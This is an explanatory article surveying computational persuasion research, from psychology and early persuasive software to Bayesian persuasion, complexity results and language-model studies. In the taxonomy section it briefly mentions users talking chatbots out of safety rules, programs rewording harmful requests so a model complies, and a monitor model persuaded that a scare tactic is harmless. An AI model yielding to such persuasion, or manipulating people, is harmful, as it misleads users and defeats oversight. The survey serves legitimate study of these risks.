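# Computational Persuasion: How the Research Is Organised and What Remains Unsolved for Persuasive AI

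## What is persuasion, and how did computers come into it?

Computational persuasion is the study of how machines model, produce, measure, detect and resist attempts to change what someone believes or does. Researchers call whoever makes the attempt the persuader and its target the persuadee, and either can be a person or an AI system. The field borrows its idea of persuasion from psychology and communication studies. Its first systems came out of research on human-computer interaction in the 1990s, and most current work concerns large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

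The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to choose. *Must Read*, a survey of the field by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), describes this working definition as widely adopted.

Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* illustrates the conditions with examples from student life. The first is success, since nobody says "I persuaded her, but I failed". Intent rules out accidental influence. If a student sees someone asleep on a couch and decides to take a nap, the sleeper has influenced the student without trying to (this example comes from another textbook chapter, *Persuasion*). Freedom distinguishes talking a roommate into lending a textbook from simply taking it. Communication distinguishes asking the roommate to go downstairs and clean the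 kitchen from pushing them down the stairs. The last condition, a change of mental state, applies even when the goal is to change behaviour. If a friend persuades Alex to add a second subject to his degree, Alex first comes to think it is a good idea.

O'Keefe says these features describe clear cases and accepts that some cases will be unclear, such as the roommate who hands over the textbook under threat of eviction. Two of the conditions cause problems when computers are involved. One is the requirement that the attempt succeed. *Persuasion* also counts failed attempts as persuasion, as does much of the computing literature, because an experimenter can set up an attempt but has to find out whether it had an effect.

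The other is intent. BJ Fogg, the Stanford researcher who founded the study of persuasive computers, pointed out in *Persuasive Computers* (1998) that a rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas without persuading them, because it has no intentions. A machine has none of its own either, so the intent has to come from people: the designer of a video game meant to teach children healthy habits, a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier, or a dieter who buys a calorie counter to change their own eating. This account works well for a calorie counter, but less well for a chatbot that changes someone's mind when nobody intended it to. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose task was to check the company's LaMDA model for discriminatory language, became convinced that the model was sentient. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) cites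 the case as a reason to drop intent altogether, and defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. Under so broad a definition, a chatbot's random error and a deliberate campaign can both count as persuasion.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

Much of the argument about persuasive AI turns on how the influence works. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, and El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw the main lines in much the same places:

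- Rational persuasion is open influence through reasons and evidence that the persuadee can examine and reject.
- Manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines the persuadee's reasoning, often covertly.
- Deception is manipulation that works by giving the persuadee a false belief.
- Coercion is influence through threats or incentives that the target cannot realistically resist.

Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means arranging a choice so that people predictably lean one way, without forbidding any option or noticeably changing what it costs. The standard example is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. People dispute whether nudges are manipulative. For instance, patients seem more willing to have an operation when told that it has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% fatality rate. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of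 Philosophy, 2018) reports that philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who deliberately chooses the first wording is manipulating the patient.

Jones and Bergen, like El-Sayed and colleagues, use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, while some philosophers keep the word for the rational kind. The wider usage prevails in AI research, largely because a person or a model told to change someone's opinion will usually mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. So a finding that a model is persuasive doesn't show whether it argued honestly.

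### Two ideas from psychology

To explain why a message works, computer scientists tend to draw on one of two sources. One is the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. It starts from the observation that people give messages very different amounts of thought ("elaboration"). They think more when a message is relevant to them or they already know about the subject, and less when they are distracted. People who think hard take the "central route" and consider whether the evidence is valid and what would follow from the proposal. People who think little take the "peripheral route" and rely on easier cues, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of reasons given.

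Petty (2020) illustrates this in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model* with an experiment he and Cacioppo published in 1984. Students read about a plan to raise tuition fees, either at their own university or at a comparable one far away. Some read three strong arguments, some three weak ones, and some all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the arguments by their quality. The others in effect counted them, and found six more persuasive than three, even though half of the six were weak.

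When people change their attitudes after careful thought, the new attitudes last longer, predict behaviour better and resist later opposing messages better. Two messages can therefore produce the same shift on the day but have very different effects a month later. An experiment that measures attitudes only on the day won't detect this difference.

The model is harder to apply to a text than it looks, because the same factor can affect persuasion in different ways. A good mood may serve as a crude cue ("if I feel good, I must like it"), make a careful reader more likely to expect good consequences, or change how much the reader thinks. Someone who has only the text, and no information about the reader, cannot tell which of these happened.

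The second source is a list. The psychologist Robert Cialdini reduced decades of research on compliance to six principles:

- reciprocity: people return favours
- consistency: people act in line with what they have already said or done
- social proof: people who are unsure copy others
- liking: people say yes to those they find attractive or similar to themselves
- authority: people follow apparent experts
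- scarcity: people want more of what is running out

*The Science of Persuasion*, a page from Cialdini's own company, Influence at Work, gives everyday examples. Diners tipped about 3% more when they got one mint with the bill and 14% more when they got two. Four times as many homeowners agreed to put an ugly road-safety board on their lawn if they had put a small card in the window ten days earlier. The page gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so these numbers are better as illustrations than as estimates. Cialdini has since added a seventh principle, unity, which is the pull of a shared identity.

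Cialdini calls the principles shortcuts, which would put them near the low-effort end of Petty's scale, but they don't always belong there. For example, Petty notes that a speaker's expertise can also make a careful reader more confident in their own thoughts about the message. Cialdini's list is popular in computing partly because its six named categories are easy to turn into labels for a dataset or instructions for a chatbot.

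### From captology to chatbots

*Captology* (Fogg, 1997), presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, proposed a new field and named it from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". Its modest examples included a CD-ROM to get children to eat vegetables and a pocket organiser that would encourage students to spend sensibly. Fogg's paper of the following year added a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer leaves the chosen training zone, and a museum exhibit where visitors made hypothetical sexual choices and saw how these affected their chances of contracting HIV. It also sorted such products by how people respond to them. A computer could persuade as a tool that makes something easier, as a medium that lets people experience a cause and its effect, or as a "social actor" that praises and encourages.

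The designers of most of these products had decided everything in advance. Two decades later, Chalaguine, Hadoux and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in health software, as they reported in *Domain Modelling in Computational Persuasion for Behaviour Change in Healthcare*. The software consisted mostly of heavily scripted questionnaires, diaries, games and reminders. A user who had an objection to taking more exercise could not raise it or get an answer.

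A second line of work built the arguments into the program. An early step towards this, without any dialogue, was a trial in Aberdeen reported in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters* (Lennox, Osman and colleagues, 2001). Experts wrote phrases and decision rules, and a program used them to assemble a letter for each smoker based on that smoker's answers to a questionnaire. The rules sorted smokers into seven categories by how ready they were to stop and how they weighed the pros and cons, then chose passages on, for example, the three difficulties each person was most likely to face.

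Later systems could respond to what the user said. A chatbot from 2008, described in the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), searched a stored map of arguments for the best path to its conclusion and updated its record of the user's beliefs whenever the user agreed or disagreed. Chalaguine and colleagues called this kind of program an automated persuasion system and used "computational persuasion" only for this argument-centred approach, though the term now covers the whole field. The main constraint was obtaining the arguments. To persuade someone to exercise, for example, a system needs a store of the person's likely excuses and replies to them. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (2019), Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues developed methods for acquiring excuses, replies and information about when to use which argument, and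 found that this made a chatbot more persuasive.

In the same years, other researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new text into categories, such as appeals to emotion and appeals to logic. These too worked only within limits set by their builders.

Large language models removed those bounds. A language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues, typically from hundreds of billions of words of human writing. It produces text by making these predictions one after another. The text a user or developer gives it to work from is called the prompt, and can be as short as "persuade this person to give to charity". After the initial training and before public release, developers train the model further to shape how it behaves, which is called post-training. For instance, they may collect ratings of its answers and adjust the model to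 make highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

Jones and Bergen trace persuasive output to each of these stages. The training text contains many examples of human persuasion for the model to imitate, post-training can reward the model for being persuasive, and the prompt can include an instruction to persuade. Nobody has to write the arguments or anticipate objections, because the model can reply to almost anything a user types. But researchers can't look up why it made a particular move, as they could with the 2008 chatbot by following a path through a diagram. Bozdag and colleagues similarly describe a gain in capability and a loss of interpretability. They also point out that the same model can now persuade, be persuaded, or judge the persuasion of others.

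### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people how much they agree, from 0 to 100, that their city should ban cars from its centre. The researchers then randomly assign half of them to chat for ten minutes with a language model prompted to argue for the ban, and the other half, the control group, to chat with the same model about cooking. Everyone then answers the question again.

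| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat about the ban | 48 | 57 | +9 |
| Chat about cooking | 48 | 50 | +2 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (57 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 7

Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the model with nine points. Two of those points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because of something in the news or because people answer differently the second time. Researchers usually call the result seven percentage points, because the scale runs from 0 to 100. This is an average, so it does not mean that 7% of people changed their minds. The average would be the same if everyone moved seven points or if one person in ten moved seventy and the rest did not move.

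Whether seven points is a large shift also depends on how widely opinions differed beforehand. The standard deviation measures this spread, and is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. If it is 28 points here, the effect is 7 ÷ 28, or 0.25 standard deviations. On a question where the standard deviation is 14, the same shift would be 0.5 standard deviations. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare a study that used a 0 to 100 scale with one that used a 1 to 7 scale.

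When the outcome is something people either do or don't do, an effect in percentage points is the difference between two groups in the share of people who do it. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a pooled analysis of 32 comparisons of computer-tailored help for smokers, in which 20% of those who got the help stopped smoking, against 14% of the comparison groups. The difference is six percentage points. The same analysis gives the effect as 0.16 on a standardised scale, which sounds much less impressive.

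The Aberdeen trial shows why such numbers need careful reading. Six months after the letters went out, Lennox and colleagues confirmed that 3.5% of the smokers sent a tailored letter had stopped, compared with 4.4% of those sent a standard letter and 2.6% of those sent none. The standard letter's advantage over no letter was 1.8 percentage points. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the relative advantage was 66%, with a margin of error from −4% to 186%, so chance alone could have produced it. Tailoring, the point of the system, brought no detectable gain in quitting over the standard letter.

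Saliva tests also confirmed these cases. Of 2,553 participants, 154 said they had stopped smoking. The tests confirmed 89 of them, and another 33 had started again before anyone could take a sample. Just over a fifth of the control group's respondents said they remembered receiving a letter about stopping smoking that the researchers had never sent. An agreement scale has no equivalent test, so the researchers in the invented study would have to accept the numbers people gave them.

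## How can persuasion be modelled formally?

Researchers have built three main kinds of formal model to try to explain why people are persuaded, since experiments can measure how much people's views change without showing why. The first uses a message's wording to predict whether it will succeed. The second, from the study of argumentation, explicitly records what the persuadee believes and cares about. The third, from economics, treats persuasion as choosing what information to reveal to someone who reasons perfectly.

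### Predicting success from the text

To learn which messages persuade, a program needs many examples of success and failure. Much of the early data came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Someone who is open to changing their mind posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasons, and other users argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains what changed. The delta therefore records the poster's own judgement of a particular reply.

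In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,600 of these discussions. Although the forum is meant for open-minded people, about 70% of the posters they analysed gave no delta. When at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, and early challengers did better even among first-time challengers. Challengers who exchanged a few replies with the poster succeeded more often, but after five rounds they had almost no chance.

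To isolate the effect of wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of argument with the losing one from the same discussion whose opening reply had the most similar vocabulary. In one pair, both challengers answered a post that said drivers should choose their own speed. One listed questions, such as who would decide what counts as reckless and how courts would assign blame after a crash. The other, who won the delta, wrote at greater length about what happens when a driver doing 35 miles an hour shares the road with one who wants to do 65.

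A classifier then tried to pick the winners in 807 pairs it had not seen, where guessing would be right half the time. Given only the words in each reply, it was right 59.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always chosen the longer reply. Given measures of vocabulary overlap between the reply and the original post, it was right 65.1% of the time. The best single predictor was using different content words from the poster's, perhaps because new words tend to bring new information. Winning replies also had more links and calmer language. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the replies to win.

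They also tried to predict from the original post alone whether its author would change their mind. People did no better than chance at this. The classifier scored 0.54, meaning that given one poster who changed their mind and one who did not, it would correctly identify which was which 54% of the time.

In *Is This Post Persuasive?*, Wei, Liu and Li (2016) used karma, the votes for a comment minus the votes against, instead of deltas, because only 0.5% of the 374,472 comments they analysed from long discussions had received a delta. They trained a program to rank the first ten comments in each discussion by karma. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, a random order scored 0.56 and the order in which the comments appeared scored 0.69. Surface features such as length scored 0.66, while features of the argument, such as how many sentences made a case and how original they were, scored 0.73.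 Signs of community interest, such as the number of replies, scored slightly lower than the argument features at first but overtook them once a discussion had more than 20 comments.

Karma measures the approval of onlookers, most of whom may have already agreed with the comment. It is correlated with persuasion, since 79% of the comments that won a delta had more karma than the median comment in their discussion, but a program trained on karma learns to predict popularity.

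*Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) took account of the political and religious ideology of people reading online debates, and found that the prior beliefs associated with it mattered more than the debaters' language. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) found a similar pattern in its debate data, where a model that used the text predicted outcomes with 58% accuracy and one that used the speaker's identity reached 61%. The framework also inferred audience types from people's responses, and these types corresponded to the political affiliations listed in their profiles.

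Wording still has some effect. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) used 5,185 responses to argument summaries, and its classifiers predicted belief change better than the 33% baseline even without information about the reader's personality. But finding a more receptive reader would often help a persuader more than finding a better text.

Forum data has other limits. It has no control group, and anyone who changes their mind without saying so is counted as unpersuaded. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that when a discussion branches, nobody can tell which chain of arguments changed someone's mind unless that person explains it. The posters have also volunteered to hear objections, unlike most people who see a political advertisement. A classifier trained on text alone makes the same prediction about a message for every reader.

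### Arguing with a model of the persuadee

The computer scientist Anthony Hunter and his colleagues design automated persuasion systems around the person being persuaded, or persuadee. Each system has three parts: an argument graph showing which arguments on a topic attack which others, a model of the persuadee, and a strategy for choosing what to say next. The model of the persuadee records how far the person accepts each argument (their beliefs) and what matters to them (their concerns).

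*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) explains why a persuader needs to consider both beliefs and concerns. A student may refuse to give up smoking because they believe they will become anxious and lose weight, or because they believe they will overeat and gain it, and an adviser who addresses the wrong belief will not persuade them. A charity fundraiser who stops a professor in the street will do better to mention the hospital's cancer research than its hearing equipment, even if the professor believes both claims, because the claims address different concerns.

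Suppose a system is built to persuade a smoker to join a stop-smoking programme, and its graph contains four arguments. The belief values are invented for this example and show how far the smoker accepts each argument on first hearing it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

| | Argument | Attacks | Belief | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | You should join the programme | | 0.9 | |
| B | If I stop smoking, I will put on weight | A | 0.8 | |
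| C | The programme includes free exercise classes | B | 0.6 | Fitness |
| D | The money you save will pay for healthier food | B | 0.8 | Money |

The smoker likes the idea of the programme until the worry about weight comes up. In the update rule that Hadoux and colleagues use, an attack multiplies the belief in its target by one minus the belief in the attacker:

belief in A after B = 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.18

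The program can reply with C or D, and either one weakens the objection:

belief in B after C = 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32

belief in B after D = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.16

Since the smoker no longer believes B (anything below 0.5 counts as disbelief), A recovers. It regains part of the distance to full belief, and the weaker B has become, the larger that part is:

belief in A after C = 0.18 + (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.18) = 0.74

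belief in A after D = 0.18 + (1 − 0.16) × (1 − 0.18) = 0.87

If beliefs were all that mattered, the program would choose D. But suppose that 60% of people like this smoker care more about fitness than about money, and 40% the reverse. The program multiplies the final belief in A by this share:

score for C = 0.74 × 0.6 = 0.44

score for D = 0.87 × 0.4 = 0.35

So it mentions the exercise classes, although the smoker finds that argument less convincing. Because of the multiplication, an argument has to do reasonably well on both counts. The multiplication and the update rule are both design choices. Hadoux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested rules of this type against how people's beliefs change.

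In a longer conversation, the program also has to account for what the smoker might say next. A graph with a hundred arguments allows too many conversations to check them all, so the program samples them using Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It simulates a reply, guesses which objections the smoker would raise, continues to the end of the conversation and scores the result. After many simulations, it makes the reply that led to the best scores.

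To test this, Hadoux and colleagues wrote 146 arguments about the £9,000 a year that British students were paying in tuition fees, and had 80 people rate their belief in each one. Other volunteers matched the arguments to concerns such as fairness or employment, and another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance. The researchers used those rankings to learn how to predict a new user's priorities from a short personality test and some background questions.

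In the experiment, 245 people rated how strongly they were for or against abolishing the fees, on a scale from −3 to 3. Each then talked to a chatbot that argued the opposite side, and picked their objections from a menu. The chatbot chose its replies strategically for 126 of them and picked at random from the available counterarguments for the other 119.

| | Tailored replies | Random replies |
|---|---|---|
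| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change in the intended direction | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Participants who moved in the intended direction | 52% | 49% |

A shift of 0.162 on a scale six points wide is 2.7 percentage points, and tailoring accounts for only about 0.4 of them. Hadoux and colleagues stress that the change from before to after was statistically significant only for the tailored chatbot. That is weak evidence that tailoring worked, because two nearly identical results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. A direct comparison of the two groups' final opinions found no significant difference. The researchers described the tailored system as "superior" in the abstract of an early version of the paper, but dropped the word in the journal version.

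In 83% of the experiment's tailored conversations, the chatbot answered every objection the user raised. Under the classical theory of argument graphs, a person should accept an argument if all its attackers are defeated. Yet only 56% of the people in those conversations moved towards the chatbot's position at all, and most of them by less than one point.

The menu also limited which objections users could raise. In 15% of the tailored conversations, the user at some point disagreed with the chatbot but found none of the listed objections suitable, so the model could not represent their reason for disagreeing.

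### Persuading a perfectly rational judge

Hunter's systems don't assume that people reason well, but in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow assumed that people reason perfectly and asked whether anyone could still persuade them. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

The main example in Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants the right verdict, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know at the start that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which experts to call. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report the result truthfully.

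Suppose the prosecutor designs an investigation that always gives an "incriminating" result when the defendant is guilty, and does the same with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 40 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is:

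(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases, although everyone knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. An investigation that revealed nothing would have left the probability of guilt at 0.3 and produced no convictions, while one that always found the truth would have produced convictions in 30% of cases.

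The figure of 3/7 is the most that the prosecutor can get away with. If q is the share of innocent defendants who get an incriminating result, the judge will convict only as long as the guilty in that group are at least as numerous as the innocent:

0.3 ≥ 0.7 × q, so q ≤ 3/7

If q were larger, an incriminating result would no longer convince the judge, who would acquit everyone. Economists call this limit on q an obedience constraint, because it makes following the sender's recommendation the receiver's best choice. No investigation could produce convictions more than 60% of the time. The judge's beliefs across all possible results must average to the initial 0.3 (here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3), so a belief of 0.5 can occur at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% of the time.

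The judge knows that the investigation favours the prosecution and allows for it exactly. But they can't see the evidence that a fairer investigation would have produced, and given what they can see, conviction is as good a decision as acquittal. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation without lying, because the judge is right equally often whether they follow the evidence or ignore it. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100. One who follows the evidence is also right in 70, correctly convicting 30 people and correctly acquitting 40.

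The result depends on commitment, which means the prosecutor must choose the investigation before knowing its outcome and cannot hide or change the findings. A prosecutor who was free to say anything would say "incriminating" every time, and the judge, knowing this, would ignore it. Few persuaders can bind themselves like this in practice, though people who deal with each other repeatedly may learn each other's habits, which has a similar effect.

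The model also omits most of what the psychologists in the previous section studied. Its judge never gets tired or distracted, and doesn't care whether the prosecutor is likeable. The judge and prosecutor also start with the same beliefs, whereas differences in prior belief mattered a lot in the debate data.

The messages in Bayesian persuasion are also simpler than real ones. In another standard example, a professor writes a reference for a student who is either strong or weak, and the letter can say only "recommend" or "do not recommend". *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces these labels with ordinary language. One language model plays the professor, reads a description of the student and writes a letter. A second plays the employer, reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student. To represent the professor's commitment, the employer's prompt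 explains how the professor writes letters.

The set of possible letters is too large to search, so Li and colleagues search over prompts instead, for example by varying how much detail the professor should give. The program looks for a better prompt for one side, then a better reply from the other, and repeats this until neither side can gain by changing. In simple versions of three problems (the reference letter, a courtroom and policing), the method reproduced the results of the classical theory. It also found effective strategies for longer exchanges that the classical methods cannot handle. Language models played every part, so the results are weak evidence of how a human employer would read the letter.

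*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) drops the requirement that the persuader make a commitment in advance. The persuader explains during the conversation how its information relates to the truth, as when a seller says "I only recommend this model to people who drive a lot". The persuadee then has to decide whether to believe the explanation, a problem that Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions rule out. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) uses the theory to evaluate language models. It measured how much they gained by revealing information selectively, and found that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 gained considerably more.

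### How hard is it to choose what to say?

A lawyer with 30 true facts, each of which they can mention or leave out, has more than a billion possible selections. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) formalises this choice as the problem of deciding, given a set of facts, a claim and a threshold, whether some selection of the facts would raise the listener's belief in the claim to the threshold.

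In this model each fact rules out some of the ways the world might be. The listener's belief in the claim is then:

probability of the remaining possibilities in which the claim is true ÷ probability of all remaining possibilities

Persuasion is difficult to model because facts change each other's meaning. Suppose someone is selling a used car. "The engine was replaced last year" suggests that the car has had serious trouble, and "it has done 150,000 miles" suggests that it is worn out. A buyer who hears both may be reassured, because the mileage explains the replacement and most of the miles were on the old engine. A seller who judged each fact separately would have kept quiet about both.

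Wojtowicz concluded that the problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a huge range of other problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. But checking a selection is easy, since the listener only has to work out one probability. Wojtowicz suggests that this asymmetry helps explain why people accept arguments from others even when all the facts are public, because they can check an argument that they would have struggled to find themselves. It may also explain why law and public relations have needed so much skilled labour.

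The original proof was wrong. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, noticed that it dealt only with the case where the persuader wants the listener to be completely certain, and that this case is easy. True facts can only rule out possibilities, so if any selection of them makes the listener certain, stating all of them does too. The error was to assume that if no element is common to all the sets in a group, then no two of the sets overlap. The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} are a counterexample, because no number is in all three but every pair shares one.

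Grastien then gave a new proof that the general problem is NP-hard after all. It uses a known hard puzzle, which is to choose sets from a collection so that every item appears exactly once. Grastien turned each set into a fact that rules out some possibilities unfavourable to the claim and some favourable ones. The numbers are set so that the persuader can reach the threshold only by ruling out everything unfavourable and as little as possible of the rest. Any selection of facts that does this also solves the puzzle.

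This kind of result concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy, for instance when each fact is a separate measurement and the persuader need only report the high ones. Persuaders also rarely need the best possible selection. Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) had already found that a different task, designing the best signal in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, also becomes intractable when the persuadee has several independent options whose payoffs follow different distributions.

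Wojtowicz's theorem applies to machines as much as to people, so it doesn't quite support Li and colleagues' suggestion that it helps explain why language models are so good at persuasion. However, a language model can easily produce and compare many candidate arguments, and that may be all a persuader needs in practice.

### What changed when language models took over

With a language model, nobody has to write the arguments in advance or offer the user a menu of objections, but there is no longer an explicit model of the persuadee. The tuition-fee chatbot represented its user as a list of numbers, which a researcher could read and compare with what the user really thought. A language model may respond to the same user much more aptly, but it contains no such list and no stated rule for how an argument should change the numbers. This becomes a practical problem when researchers use a language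 model as a simulated persuadee, playing the person to be persuaded in an automated test.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) examined how well such simulations match people. Human participants debated GPT-5 and reported their belief after every message. Roughly half barely changed their belief. The rest tended to shift a good deal early on and then drift partly back, a pattern that surveys taken only before and after the conversation would have missed.

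Moore and colleagues then built a simulated persuadee with explicit beliefs. For each claim, such as "social media are making people stupid", the persuadee has a network of three or four related beliefs, such as whether short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments, a fixed rule adjusts the probabilities in the network, and the language model writes a reply that fits the new state. They compared this with a language model prompted to play the persuadee, and with another that had a description of the network in its prompt but no rule for updating it.

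One of their tests replaced the persuader with a program that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. On average, this repetition moved both ordinary language models further than GPT-5's real arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, it raised the simulated persuadee's belief from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03. The persuadee with the explicit network moved less in response to the repetition than to the arguments. When the researchers ranked the program with five leading language models, it came first or second against the ordinary simulations and last against the network. Using reinforcement learning to train a persuader against the ordinary simulations could therefore reward messages that contain no real argument.

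The evidence that the network behaves like a person is more mixed. A language model rated the human likeness of conversations at 81 out of 100 for the network, 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary simulations. Moore and colleagues also compared the simulations with the beliefs that particular people had reported about a single claim. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both alternatives, a gap they consider too small to be decisive. The network also cannot represent trust in the speaker or a threat to someone's identity. Each claim needs a new network, which Moore and colleagues say may be impractical on a large scale.

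## How is research on AI persuasion divided into categories?

Bozdag and colleagues classify research on AI persuasion by whether the AI acts as persuader, persuadee or persuasion judge. A judge rates, classifies or detects persuasion by others. A chatbot is a persuadee, for instance, when a user tries to talk it out of its safety rules. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, language models played both the persuader and the persuadee.

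Bozdag and colleagues also divide research by task. Evaluating persuasion means detecting it or measuring how well it works. Generating persuasion covers methods for producing it and its uses, such as negotiation and debate. Safeguarding persuasion means preventing harmful influence and teaching models which influence to accept.

Bozdag and colleagues started from a few foundational works, then looked at the papers these works cited and the later papers that cited them. As the collection grew, they sorted it into groups, which they used to guide further searches. They left out papers that did not have persuasion as a main aim or made no clear contribution to modelling, generating or evaluating it. They kept more than 150 papers and list the rejected ones, with reasons, in a public spreadsheet. The survey has since appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, according to Bozdag's page.

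Because this method used the categories to help select the papers, the papers' fit with them is little evidence that the categories are good. Following citations can also miss communities that rarely cite each other. Calvaresi, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, used a stricter procedure for their review of health software. They searched five named databases with a published list of keywords, had two reviewers check each paper independently, and kept 92 of the 220 papers they found.

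### Nine combinations

Three roles and three tasks make nine combinations. Bozdag and colleagues discuss the tasks from the point of view of each role but don't arrange the combinations in a grid, so the placement of some examples below is debatable. Most of the examples are studies they describe, but the example about gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality) is a proposal by El-Sayed and colleagues.

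The last column uses an invented product as an example. A health service runs a chatbot that answers parents' questions about the measles vaccine and encourages them to book an appointment. A second model, the monitor, reads the conversations and alerts staff if the chatbot uses scare tactics.

| Task and role | What researchers do | Example | In the vaccination service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating, persuader | Measure whether a model changes minds | People rate a claim before and after reading a model's argument | Compare bookings with and without the chatbot |
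| Evaluating, persuadee | Measure how easily a model gives way | A model rates its agreement from 1 to 5 after each message from another model | See whether a parent can talk the chatbot into a vaccine myth |
| Evaluating, judge | Test how well a model assesses persuasion | A model ranks arguments, and researchers compare its ranking with people's | Compare the monitor's alerts with nurses' opinions |
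| Generating, persuader | Build a model that persuades | A system called PersuaBot drafts a reply and checks each part against retrieved facts | Train the chatbot to answer common worries |
| Generating, persuadee | Write messages that persuade a model | A program rewords harmful requests so that a model will comply | Write trick messages for testing the chatbot |
| Generating, judge | Use a model's verdicts to improve persuasive text | One model checks the quality of persuasive dialogues that other models write | Let the monitor choose between draft replies |
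| Safeguarding, persuader | Keep a model from manipulating people | Testers try to provoke a model into gaslighting | Stop the chatbot inventing risks |
| Safeguarding, persuadee | Teach a model when to yield | Training favours conversations that end in the right answer, whether the model changed its mind or held firm | Have the chatbot accept that a child has an allergy but reject the myth |
| Safeguarding, judge | Use a model to catch harmful persuasion | A classifier flags chat messages that try to manipulate people into a security breach | Have the monitor alert staff |

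The service could do well in one row and badly in another. A chatbot that raises bookings might still agree with a parent who insists that the vaccine is dangerous, and a trial that counted only bookings would not reveal this. One model can also have two roles at once. The monitor is a judge, but it also becomes a persuadee if something in a conversation convinces it that a scare tactic is harmless. Bozdag and colleagues warn that this could undermine the growing use of language models as judges.

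Research is spread very unevenly over the grid. A diagram in an earlier version of the survey lists 24 papers under evaluating, 30 under generating and only five under safeguarding. Two of those five, by Burtell and Woodside and by El-Sayed and colleagues, describe dangers and suggest remedies without testing them. The other three are about selective acceptance, a model's ability to be persuaded by good arguments and resist bad ones. Bozdag and colleagues say safeguarding has the least prior work of the three tasks, partly because models have only recently become persuasive enough to worry people.

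The persuader is the most studied role. Work on the persuadee consists mostly of attacks on models, though it is broadening. For instance, *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) examines whether persuading an AI agent about one subject changes how it does later, unrelated tasks. Outside safeguarding, the least studied combination is probably the judge that helps to generate persuasion, which has no heading of its own in the survey.

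### Lists of techniques

Researchers also classify the techniques used in persuasive messages. Bozdag and colleagues describe lists of between eight and 40 techniques. *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests* (Chen and Yang, 2021) proposes eight, intended for any kind of text. PersuasionForGood, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, uses ten. Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) identified 22 in memes, and Zeng and colleagues (2024) grouped 40 under 13 broader strategies.

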